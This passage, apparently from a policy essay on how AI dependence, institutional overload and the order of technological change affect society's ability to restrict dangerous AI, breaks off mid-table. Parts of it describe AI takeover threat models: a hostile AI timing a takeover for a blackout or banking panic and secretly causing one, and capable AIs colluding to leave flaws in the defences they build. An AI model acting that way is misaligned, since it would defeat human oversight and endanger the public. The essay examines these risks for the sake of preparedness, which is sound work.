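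Banks are a more dangerous target because they depend on trust. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could make cyberattacks on the financial system more effective, and that firms using similar models might all react to a shock in the same way. People's expectations could make things worse. After the French attack, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, advised people to keep a few weeks' spending in cash. That is sensible for one household, but if millions did it in the same week, banks could run short of notes even without being attacked.

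A crisis in one area can delay preparation in another, as the Covid-19 pandemic did. Governments postponed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty's review conference from 2020 to August 2022. They also postponed the review of the treaty banning biological weapons from 2021 to late 2022, even though the pandemic had shown how much damage a disease could do. A shock that people blame on AI might instead draw attention to AI, as the July break-in did. But officials restoring power to hospitals have little time to design a licensing system for AI, even if AI caused the blackout.

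A crisis could also make a takeover attempt more likely to succeed. Carlsmith points out that a war might make power easier for AIs to seize, and anything else that kept security staff and leaders busy could have a similar effect. A hostile AI that had been waiting for better odds might act during a blackout and a banking panic, even though it had become no more capable. A developer that judged the model safe under normal conditions would not have accounted for this. Such an AI would also have a reason to cause the crisis itself, if it could do so without people tracing it back to the AI.

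### Kasirzadeh's accumulative argument

A catastrophe might not need a single AI that seizes power. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligence suddenly destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, from an accumulative one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), the argument for the accumulative kind has these steps:

1. Many different AI systems cause disturbances that are local and may be minor at first.
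2. Each disturbance spreads to the parts of society connected with it, such as the economy, politics or the military.
3. Disturbances from different sources meet and make each other worse.
4. As the damage builds up, society becomes less able to correct it, so the next disturbance is more likely to add to the problem.
5. Eventually some event that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

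Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, false content has made public debate nearly impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Countries are too busy with their own emergencies to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

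The first two steps are easy to accept, since the surge in court filings and the false security reports are disturbances of this kind. There is less evidence for the third step. Overloaded conferences don't appear to have slowed courts, or vice versa.

The fourth step carries most of the weight, and a simple equation shows why. Let *D* be the share of society's institutions that are not working properly. AI adds new damage *s* each year, and working institutions repair some of the old damage, so that

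change in *D* per year = *s* − *rD*(1 − *D*)

Repair depends on *D* because there has to be something to fix, and on 1 − *D* because only working institutions can fix it. With *r* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.064, damage settles at 20%. If a shock pushes damage up to 70%, society slowly recovers, but above 80%, too few working institutions are left to do the repairs and the rest fail as well.

| | Damage settles at | Collapse begins above | Largest shock society survives |
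|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates of harm and repair | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Harm rises by half | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Harm and repair both rise by half | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

A 50% increase in steady, survivable harm cuts the largest shock that society can survive by two thirds. If yearly harm exceeds 0.1, repair can't keep up at any level, and society collapses even without a shock. The numbers are invented, but they show that Kasirzadeh's conclusion doesn't require any single AI system to be very dangerous. The last row also shows how much the outcome depends on whether repair improves as harm increases.

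### Resistance and reform

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kasirzadeh's scenario and others like it include feedback that increases the risk but none that reduces it. People in these scenarios do little to resist as their society fails. Jedlička argues that real people interpret what is happening, organise, strike, vote and sometimes riot. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI.

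Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) gives the Black Death as a historical example. The plague killed 30% to 50% of Europeans in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce everywhere. Lords in eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down. Lords in the west did not, and feudalism weakened there. The same shock can therefore strengthen one society's institutions and damage another's.

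People may even react before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when the expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to alter how AI develops, or whether superhuman AI appears at all. The bills in Congress and the employees' petition for a slowdown might be early examples, though neither had yet stopped a developer.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and leaves open when corrective feedback becomes too weak. Jedlička also gives good reasons to expect resistance, but much weaker ones to expect that it will lead to repair. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the spread of machines, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can entrench the people it was aimed at. In the equation, a strike that leads to better rules raises *r*, but a civil conflict raises *s*.

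The fifth step has a separate problem. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that even an unprecedented disaster isn't existential if enough people and skills survive to rebuild. Anyone who predicts permanent collapse has to explain why survivors in every region would fail to adapt. Kasirzadeh replies to a similar objection that modern societies are far more closely connected than earlier ones, and cites how quickly Covid spread and disrupted trade, though societies also recovered from that pandemic.

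A weaker version of the argument avoids this problem and is more relevant to dangerous AI. Even temporary damage can be dangerous if it comes at the wrong time. A country whose institutions need three years to recover from a financial crisis may eventually be as strong as before, but if the first dangerous AI appears in the second year, the country will have to respond with whatever is working then. Jedlička agrees that the criticism doesn't rule out an AI takeover attempt during such a period.

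### Which institutions show strain

A response to dangerous AI depends on many institutions, and the evidence of strain is uneven.

| Institution | What a response needs from it | Evidence of strain by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review in computer science | Telling sound safety research from unsound | Strong: submissions doubled at STOC and tripled at ICLR |
| Open-source maintainers | Closing security holes before an AI can use them | Strong at curl, patchy elsewhere |
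| US federal courts | Orders against developers, and liability for harm | Moderate: more work per court from self-represented cases, few more cases overall |
| Labour market | Enough stability for governments to plan ahead | Weak, except among some young workers |
| Financial system | Payments and credit during an emergency | Warnings and more attacks, but no general crisis |
| AI testing bodies and regulators | Spotting a dangerous model and stopping it | Little public data on their workload |

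The strain is clearest where anyone can submit something with almost no effort and an expert has to judge it. Legislatures don't fit that description well. Congress has been slow to pass AI bills, but it was slow to pass legislation long before AI could write letters to its members.

The testing bodies and regulators in the last row matter most. They are partly protected from overload because only a few companies build the most capable models, and a tester can deal with each of them directly. That protection could weaken if Congress required incident reports from every large developer. Companies would have reason to report everything, because AI could write unnecessary reports with little effort and leaving out a required one could bring a fine. A new regulator would therefore need to decide, before the first reports arrived, what companies must include and which kinds of incident report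 a person must always read.

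## How dependence on AI makes it harder to restrict

A regulator who reads the right incident report in time may still hesitate to switch a model off if hospitals, banks and tax offices that could have worked without it a few years earlier no longer can.

A hypothetical insurer gives AI to its 40 claims handlers, who can each settle 25 claims a day without it, or 1,000 in total. In the first year the AI only drafts letters, and losing it would slow the firm slightly. By the fourth year, 12 handlers settle 3,000 claims a day with AI, and the firm promises customers an answer within the hour and has scrapped its old software. If the AI stopped, the 12 could settle at most 300 claims a day, and the backlog would grow by at least 2,700 a day. After a few more years, most of the handlers may never have settled a claim without AI, so they would settle even fewer.

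Dependence on AI is a matter of how hard it would be to stop using it. A firm whose staff use AI all day doesn't depend on it if they can return to their old methods tomorrow. Stopping is harder for a whole society than for a single firm. An insurer that loses its AI supplier can switch to another or hire experienced staff, but if a government restricts every supplier, thousands of firms will be trying to hire the same few people.

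It also matters what the government wants to stop.

| Restriction | Who loses most | Effect of dependence on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing work on stronger models | Developers and investors who have paid for future growth | Small for users, who keep the models they have |
| Withdrawing one model | Firms and people who rely on that model | Moderate, if rivals offer a substitute |
| Switching off all highly capable AI | Everyone who has redesigned work around it | Very large, because there is no substitute |

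A society could therefore depend heavily on weaker AI and still pause the development of dangerous AI. It would be in much more trouble if it discovered a serious fault in the models it was already using.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

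Collingridge used the term "control cost" for what it takes to remedy a mistaken decision. He found that it tends to be high for technologies that take a long time to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital and rely on specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. The largest AI data centres have all four features. An office may come to depend in other ways on its chatbot subscription, which has none of them.

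He also described how builders can create the demand they predict. Energy planners feared shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast high demand and built many power stations. Consumers got used to plentiful electricity and used more of it, which made the forecasts look right. Something similar could happen with AI if developers build more data centres than they need and sell the spare capacity cheaply until customers depend on it.

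Collingridge's main advice was to keep options open by preferring technologies that people can correct quickly and cheaply. He also wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but Genus and Stirling point out that he didn't explain how to identify them in advance or how they would prevail against powerful companies.

### How much evidence a restriction needs

A simple decision rule shows why the control cost matters. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody restricts AI, *H* the harm it would do and *C* the cost of a restriction that would prevent it. The restriction is worthwhile if *pH* > *C*, or equivalently

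*p* > *C*/*H*

If *H* is 100 and *C* is 1, a government should act once it puts the probability above 1%. If dependence raises *C* to 10, the threshold rises to 10%. If the restriction would also remove only half the risk, the threshold rises to 20%.

Evidence of danger can therefore accumulate for years without justifying a restriction. Suppose a government's estimate of *p* rises steadily from 0.5% to 6% over five years, while dependence raises the threshold from 1% to 10%. The estimate is now twelve times as high and well above the original threshold, but a restriction was never worthwhile under the rule.

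The rule is more useful for showing how dependence changes a decision than for making the decision. It has serious limits when the harm is irreversible, because a government can lift an unnecessary restriction next year but can't undo a catastrophe. This is a reason to restrict AI temporarily even below the threshold, if better evidence is likely to arrive soon. Restrictions can also do permanent harm, for instance to patients who die before a delayed drug reaches them. People also disagree enormously about *H*. Someone who counts all future generations might make it a thousand times larger, which would cut the threshold from 10% to 0.01% and justify almost any restriction on almost any suspicion.

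It also leaves out the people a shutdown would hurt. Voters would notice closed clinics and falling pensions within days, but they would never see the catastrophe the shutdown had prevented.

### Investors, lobbyists and voters

*Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reported in July 2026 that big tech companies were expected to spend another $745 billion that year. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, puts the future spending commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at over $3 trillion. Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has promised over $800 billion, almost half of it for data centre leases that have not yet begun, some lasting 30 years. These totals include some things unrelated to AI, such as content licences and consumer gadgets.

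The commitments don't measure what society would lose from a restriction. Money that a company has already spent on chips is gone whether or not it is allowed to use them. If Meta had to pay rent on an idle data centre, the rent would move money from Meta to its landlord, and society would lose whatever useful work the data centre could have been used for. But Meta would fight to avoid that rent however little society lost, so political resistance can grow faster than *C* does.

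Lenders have a stake as well. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) describes research by the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings on how the largest firms are financing the expansion and how this affects their future creditworthiness.

Ordinary savers also have a financial stake in AI. In late 2025, seven large technology companies, most of which were investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of big American firms. The economist Gita Gopinath estimated that October that a crash as large as the dot-com crash would cost American households about $20 trillion. Share prices partly reflect the profits investors expect from future models, so a pause on new models could hurt pension funds even if everyone could keep using the current ones.

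In one example from *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo imagines weak AI systems spreading through the economy while capabilities improve much faster than safety methods. So many people are making money that nobody can overcome the opposition to slowing down. Those worried about the danger wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

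The AI industry has started to spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Developers disagree about regulation, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

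It is hard to tell how much this money has achieved. Leading the Future wanted a national framework to override state AI laws, but none of the main proposals in Congress would override the stronger state laws. However, the delay in passing any of these proposals suits companies that want little regulation.

Jedlička expects the political stakes to extend well beyond investors. He imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies' employees, service firms, infrastructure providers and others whose livelihoods depend on the industry's growth. Dependence on AI might also create an opposing movement among people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Many of them would be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the textile workers of 1811 did.

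### What happens when AI goes away

Italy was an early test of restricting a popular AI service. Its data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and Italians lost access for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. A later analysis of more programmers had more mixed results, with less experienced programmers producing more during the ban. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and few firms had redesigned anything around it.

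By 2026, removing even one company's models from a large organisation could take months. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out, even though other companies offered similar models. The order was soon challenged in court.

A faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024 gives some indication of how disruptive restricting AI could be. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, but hospitals postponed operations and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled around 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but Delta needed days to recover. If AI becomes as deeply embedded as that software, even a brief shutdown could do a lot of damage. An outage of a few hours at one AI service is weaker evidence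 about a restriction that would apply to every company for months, because many of the service's users switch to a rival or wait.

Professionals can also lose the skills they would need if AI were withdrawn. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. This wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain the decline. If using AI caused it, withdrawing the AI would leave patients worse off than if the clinics had never used it.

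Beginners may never acquire the skills. In January 2026, two Anthropic researchers reported an experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who had AI help scored an average of 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. People who asked the AI to explain things, instead of just having it write the code, did much better than the rest of their group. So the loss isn't inevitable, but avoiding it depends on habits that a busy employer may not encourage.

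Skills could decline before AI replaces anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in training for a task if they expect AI to take it over. A student who thinks AI will soon read X-rays might choose another speciality. If enough students did the same, twenty years later there would be too few radiologists to do without AI, even if the AI had turned out worse than the students expected.

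Some users become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. So many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some of them said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026 despite petitions and more protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protests delayed the withdrawal by six months, which would be a long time if the model were dangerous. But a government facing an emergency would probably yield less to protests than a company retiring an outdated product.

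### Institutions that need people less

This section has so far discussed people's dependence on AI. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with institutions coming to depend less on people, which gives those institutions less reason to listen to them.

People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think much of the public's influence comes from institutions being unable to function without people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. An army that needs ordinary recruits has to avoid orders that most of them would refuse. Every modern society has had this constraint, so it is easy to underestimate.

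States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and can pay to keep the elite and the army loyal, which makes them less responsive to everyone else. A state that got most of its revenue from AI companies could be in a similar position. Citizens who wanted to restrict AI would be asking the government to cut its own income, and they could no longer stop the economy by refusing to work.

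Sharing the wealth might not solve this. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if AI took most jobs and the state taxed AI companies to support everyone, the state would gain economic power over its citizens. These payments would also raise *C*, because restricting AI would reduce every household's income.

This process has barely begun. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes still supply more than four fifths of the US federal government's revenue, and most people still live mainly on wages. The argument is about what would happen if AI took over most work.

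*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes in reply, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. People would still own the companies and the land, so they would receive the income from AI's work. A few dozen people might run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China, and with honest AI, they could foresee losing power and agree to prevent it. The notes conclude that extreme concentration of power, or AI with its own aims, is a much more likely danger than humanity as a whole losing control.

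That may be right, but it is little comfort to anyone who wants society to be able to restrict AI. The people who kept their influence would be the ones who owned AI or governed with it, and they would lose the most from restricting it. To support a restriction, they would have to believe that the danger threatened them too.

Another argument in the notes is that people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, when they will know far more than they do now and have AI to help. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to doubt this.

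*gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* argues that governments, companies and other institutions would all be coming to need people less at the same time. This is its reply to the common view that one institution will correct another, with governments regulating companies and voters replacing governments. The paper accepts that each of these answers is reasonable alone. The shared change makes such correction less certain but still possible, since some institutions will change much more slowly than others. An elected legislature, for example, still needs votes long after companies have stopped needing workers.

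### When control catches up

The historical record is better than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reports that rich democracies have had remarkable success in controlling pollution and other technological dangers over several decades. People who want controls often fail at first, but as a technology's use grows, it becomes easier to show that the harm is serious, and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. In the United States, tighter controls cut estimated yearly deaths from the pollution of coal-fired power stations from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010.

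Americans depended on coal power throughout those years, and filters and cleaner fuel made it less harmful without shutting it off. Dependence makes a technology harder to ban, but may add little to the difficulty of making it safer. It can even help, because people who will use a technology for decades have a reason to want it safe.

Wide use of AI creates customers who won't tolerate an assistant that deletes their files, insurers who have to pay for accidents, and regulators whose job is to prevent them. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped establish what became Underwriters Laboratories to test the electrical equipment that was burning down buildings. In November 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Such exclusions would also press companies to prevent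 accidents, because they would have to bear the losses themselves. But insurers base prices on past claims, and neither they nor the courts can deal with a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to make a claim.

Society can also restrict part of a technology it depends on. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, and in the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months. Airlines lost billions of dollars but had other aircraft to fly. If most of the world's airliners had shared the fault, regulators would have faced a much harder decision. Similarly, a country could probably restrict one AI model fairly easily if its hospitals and banks used several different models, but not if those models all shared a fault because their developers had trained them in similar ways.

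*Social Control of Technological Risks* acknowledges that letting controls lag behind and then catch up works only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. It also finds that technologies are hardest to manage when their capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, which describes AI well. The record is therefore much more encouraging for recurring harms, such as fraud and accidents, than for a catastrophe that happens once.

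### Keeping a shutdown affordable

If dependence raises *C*, a government can try to bring it down again before it needs to act. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a framework for cases in which AI has escaped human control and people can regain it only at extreme cost. It has three levels of response:

- Level 0 stays within a single data centre, for example by isolating a system or using an automatic kill switch.
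- Level 1 shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network.
- Level 2 shuts down power and other critical infrastructure on a scale that could harm billions of people.

Gruetzemacher argues that the authorities should use a level of response only when the damage from the AI is roughly as great as the damage the response would do. This rule has the same form and consequence as the *C*/*H* rule. If shutting down the network would leave cities without food, officials will put it off until the AI has done something at least as bad.

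His remedy is to make society better able to survive the shutdown, starting with food supplies, medicines and backup power. Leaders who know that the damage will be manageable are more likely to act when they should. Suppose preparation would reduce the damage a shutdown does from 10 to 4, with *H* still at 100. If the probability of catastrophe were 20%, a government would shut AI down whether or not it had prepared, but preparation would reduce the damage by 6. At 6%, it would act only if it had prepared, because the expected loss from leaving AI running would be 6, which is more than 4 but less than 10. At 2%, it would leave AI running, and the preparation would be useful only against storms, cyberattacks and other emergencies.

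The preparations have to last until engineers have removed the AI. Gruetzemacher warns that if they reconnect everything before then, they will have to start over. A hospital with two days of paper forms could get through a brief outage, but not one long enough to search every server in the country.

Gruetzemacher also recommends circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when something goes wrong. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. He thinks governments could introduce AI versions now with little political difficulty. A circuit breaker that failed would need to disconnect the AI rather than leave it running. He generally prefers that humans decide on the most extreme measures, because a false alarm could be disastrous.

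Circuit breakers are much less useful against dependence itself. Gruetzemacher's framework includes "slow capture", in which people gradually lose control over years as they rely on AI and their own skills decline. No reading suddenly leaves the safe range, so nothing trips the breaker. Someone has to check regularly how well an organisation would manage without AI, for example by having a tax office work without it for one day every few months. Such drills would preserve some skills and give officials a rough measure of *C* before they needed it for a decision.

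Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have exit plans for the outside computer services that support their critical functions. Most of these plans probably assume that another supplier will take over, which wouldn't help if a government had to restrict every supplier.

Lost skills can also come back. The US Naval Academy started teaching navigation by the stars again in 2015, after a break of more than a decade, partly in case satellite navigation failed. It could do this because the Navy still had people who knew how. Training costs money every year, as Ontario's masks did, and a firm that keeps 40 claims handlers in practice will have higher costs than a competitor that keeps 12. Unless a regulator requires every firm to maintain a fallback, or pays for it, the firms best prepared for a shutdown may be the first to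 lose customers.

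## Whether the order of changes can be chosen

Requiring every insurer to be able to settle claims without AI costs a firm little while it still has its 40 claims handlers, but a great deal once it has only 12. Timing matters for other effects of weaker AI too. For example, reliable AI forecasts would help a government more before a wave of unemployment than in the middle of one.

In Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut argue that the best way to prepare for advanced AI depends on which large changes come first, and that people may be able to influence the order. They think those preparing for advanced AI have badly neglected this question.

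### Three trajectories

They compare three simplified paths. In a "silent" intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. In a "turbocharged economy", AI first drives growth across many industries, people learn by trial and error to handle agents of roughly human ability, and the intelligence explosion comes later. In "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it has large effects elsewhere.

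| | Silent explosion | Growth first | Better knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by the time dangerous AI arrives | Very few | Wealth, practice with capable agents, political attention | A clearer view of the danger, new ways to reach large agreements |
| Possible losses | Very few | Jobs, the balance of power, governments that can keep up | Independent judgement, if people trust tools that mislead them |
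| Useful preparation | Plans for automated safety research and a coordinated slowdown | Plans that need strong political will, and others that work if governments fall behind | Ambitious plans for coordination, ways to test which tools deserve trust |
| Mostly wasted preparation | Rules for an economy full of AI agents | Plans that assume today's governments and little public interest in AI | Plans built around how institutions reach decisions now |

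Some of the losses and wasted preparations are inferred from the three authors' account, not stated in it. On the silent path, for instance, society would reach the dangerous moment without having become dependent on AI or overloaded by it. The three authors still consider this path unusually dangerous, because people would face the hardest problem without the tools that earlier changes might have given them.

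If growth comes first, it might leave a richer and less corrupt society that is willing to pay for safety. It might also leave a growing unemployed class, small elites making decisions in private, and wars over new technologies. So getting the changes in a good order would not be enough.

In a forum post introducing the article, Lizka Vaintrob warned that if dangerous AI does not arrive in a "normal" world, most preparation for it could prove almost worthless. The warning seems too strong for technical work, since a reliable test for scheming would be useful on all three paths. It is more convincing for politics, because a campaign designed for a Congress that had barely heard of AI risk would have been out of date by the autumn of 2026.

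The list of paths is also incomplete. A reader's reply to Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, the newsletter version of the article, proposes another early change, in which AI agents negotiate, sign contracts and trade for people. People might then no longer see most economic activity, including fraud and collusion between agents. If this change went well, easier bargaining could help people settle conflicts that they now leave to the state.

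### Betting on a silent explosion

Someone could accept all this and still prepare only for the silent explosion. AI might advance too fast for its other uses to develop and spread. Preparing for that scenario might also do the most good, because few other people would be paying attention and the world would still resemble the one in which the plans were made.

Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Sourbut find the case for this bet weak, though they don't think the bet is clearly wrong. Present systems seem close to being able to cause important changes, large technological jumps are rare, and people can adopt a tool quickly once it is good enough. About a billion people were using chatbots every week three years after ChatGPT's launch. Some tools don't need many users to have wide effects. If journalists consult automated forecasts, their readers benefit, much as everyone benefits from satellite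 data through the weather forecast. They also find many of the proposed ways to help in a silent explosion underwhelming, though they call this a subjective judgement.

A year later, their argument about speed looks weaker. Jumps are rare, but that doesn't rule out this path, because the laboratory route doesn't need any. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect that route to lead to automated AI research in 2027. But such an explosion would hardly be silent. By December 2026, voters, courts and Congress were all paying attention to AI, although the economy had changed little. None of the three paths describes that combination well. The attention also reduces the neglect that was supposed to make work on the silent path so valuable.

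The case for working on a path depends on both how likely it is and how much good people can do on it. Someone who gives the silent explosion a 60% chance should still work on the alternatives if the same effort would do more than one and a half times as much good there.

### Predicting and influencing early changes

The article describes two approaches. People can try to change the order by investing in some technologies and slowing the adoption of others. They can also try to make an early change go better whenever it comes, for example by writing legal rules for AI agents before firms employ millions of them.

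Some researchers think early changes are often better targets than later ones because they are easier to predict. They also point out that only people alive now can work on the first changes, while people in the future can work on later ones. Once AI can do this work itself, it may do so much that today's work on later problems hardly matters.

The evidence on prediction is mixed, and some of the cases where prediction was difficult come from the paper itself. In 1991, an optimistic paper about hypertext (documents that link to one another) predicted that it would be hard to reach as many readers as serious books do. The World Wide Web opened to the public that year. In 2020, lockdowns went from unthinkable to normal in many Western countries within a few months.

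Kokotajlo did much better with a scenario written in 2021. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), refers to Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" about the years up to 2025. But Kokotajlo overestimated how much AI propaganda would change the way people form beliefs. Forethought most wants to shape changes of this kind, so one good general forecast offers limited reassurance.

The argument for leaving later changes to later people depends on a reasonable gap between the first large change and dangerous AI. If the gap is ten years, new researchers and officials will have time to prepare. If it is six months, the same people will have to deal with both, and any work that takes a long time has to start now. The argument allows for such exceptions, but short timelines would create a great many of them.

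The order of changes is also hardest to influence where commercial interest is strongest. A charity can do little about how quickly firms adopt programming agents. It might achieve more with something that would benefit many people but that few would pay for, such as a program that checks whether an article misrepresents the research it cites.

Forethought has since tried to encourage others to build tools like that. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five, including notes that add context to misleading material anywhere on the internet and software that highlights persuasive but misleading sentences. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* covers tools that could help groups find deals, share secrets with a trusted AI intermediary and hold each other to account. Forethought chose the term "defense-favoured" deliberately, because coordination tools could also help people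 collude. These are designs for others to develop, so they are not yet evidence that anyone can change the order.

### Speeding up protection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier proposed a more general strategy, differential technology development, or speeding up protective technologies relative to harmful ones. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, starts from Bostrom's conjecture that unless research effectively stops, somebody will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible. If that is right, people can't avoid dangerous technologies forever, but they may be able to influence what else exists when those technologies arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas.

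A protective technology can modify the dangerous one, as the codes that lock nuclear weapons do. It can also reduce the damage without changing the dangerous technology, as airbags do, or replace that technology, as solar power can replace coal.

Encryption is a promising example of developing a defence before the threat arrives. A large enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so cryptographers designed methods that should resist one. The American standards agency published the first of these in 2024, before anyone had built such a computer. But this was a favourable case, because cryptographers knew exactly what the threat was decades in advance. Sandberg thinks the strategy works best when a protective technology acts directly on a well-understood problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies such as AI, whose effects are hard to foresee.

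Even experts looking for military uses can miss them. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated the book and used it to develop stealth aircraft.

Speeding up a technology can also take a long time. The price of solar panels falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, so a tenfold fall takes a little over ten doublings, or nearly 1,300 times as many panels. Governments and firms supported solar power for decades before it became competitive, but a defence against dangerous AI might have to mature within two or three years.

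A big practical advantage of the strategy is that a protective project doesn't need everybody's approval. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of supporting it, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. Restraint is difficult for the same reason. If ten developers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one releases it is also 89%.

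*Differential technology development* (2022), a working paper that Sandberg's chapter draws on, finds that the strategy can still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

### Buterin's defensive version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes in *d/acc* (2025) speeding up the development of tools that favour defence over attack and don't depend on a central authority. He worries that when attack is easy, frightened people will accept a protector who then stays in power permanently.

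Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, criticises the scenario's ending in which AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the best AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-best AI should be able to install filters and sensors in buildings.

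Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 15 others on average. A reduction that large would bring the number below one, and the outbreak would die out.

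These defences could be useful even if imperfect, because an AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose from a failed attack. If it would attack only with a better than 80% chance of success, a defence that cut that chance from 85% to 75% would deter it.

Buterin admits that this depends on demanding conditions: the hostile AI does not control local defences, cannot hack them all at once, and has not persuaded people that they don't need any. If the most capable AIs work together, as they do in *AI 2027*, they could also leave weaknesses in the filters and sensors, which they would probably design. Buterin's defence therefore needs several AIs of similar ability that would not all take the same side.

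The objection Buterin found most compelling was that his plan might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but that people might have only about five. He replied with ways to slow the danger down, starting with legal liability, perhaps including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that wasn't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. Buterin's strategy may therefore need deliberate delay to succeed.

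*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic for a different reason: defence has to be good enough in every relevant domain. Excellent computer security does nothing to stop a pathogen. The paper also considers a world in which dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists, whom the threat of retaliation may not deter. Partial defences would then have to work by limiting damage, since the attackers might not care about losing.

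### Tools that serve both purposes

The main objection to choosing protective technologies is that many can also be used for attack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that software for finding security holes also helps criminals exploit them, and that systems which help governments understand their societies could also help them control those societies. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI generally does not inherently favour attackers or defenders. Which side benefits depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, and the same system may favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

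Suppose criminals will have a new method of attack in 24 months and a defence will be ready in 36, leaving 12 months of exposure. A research programme then brings the defence forward by six months.

| Effect of the programme on the attack | Exposure |
|---|---|
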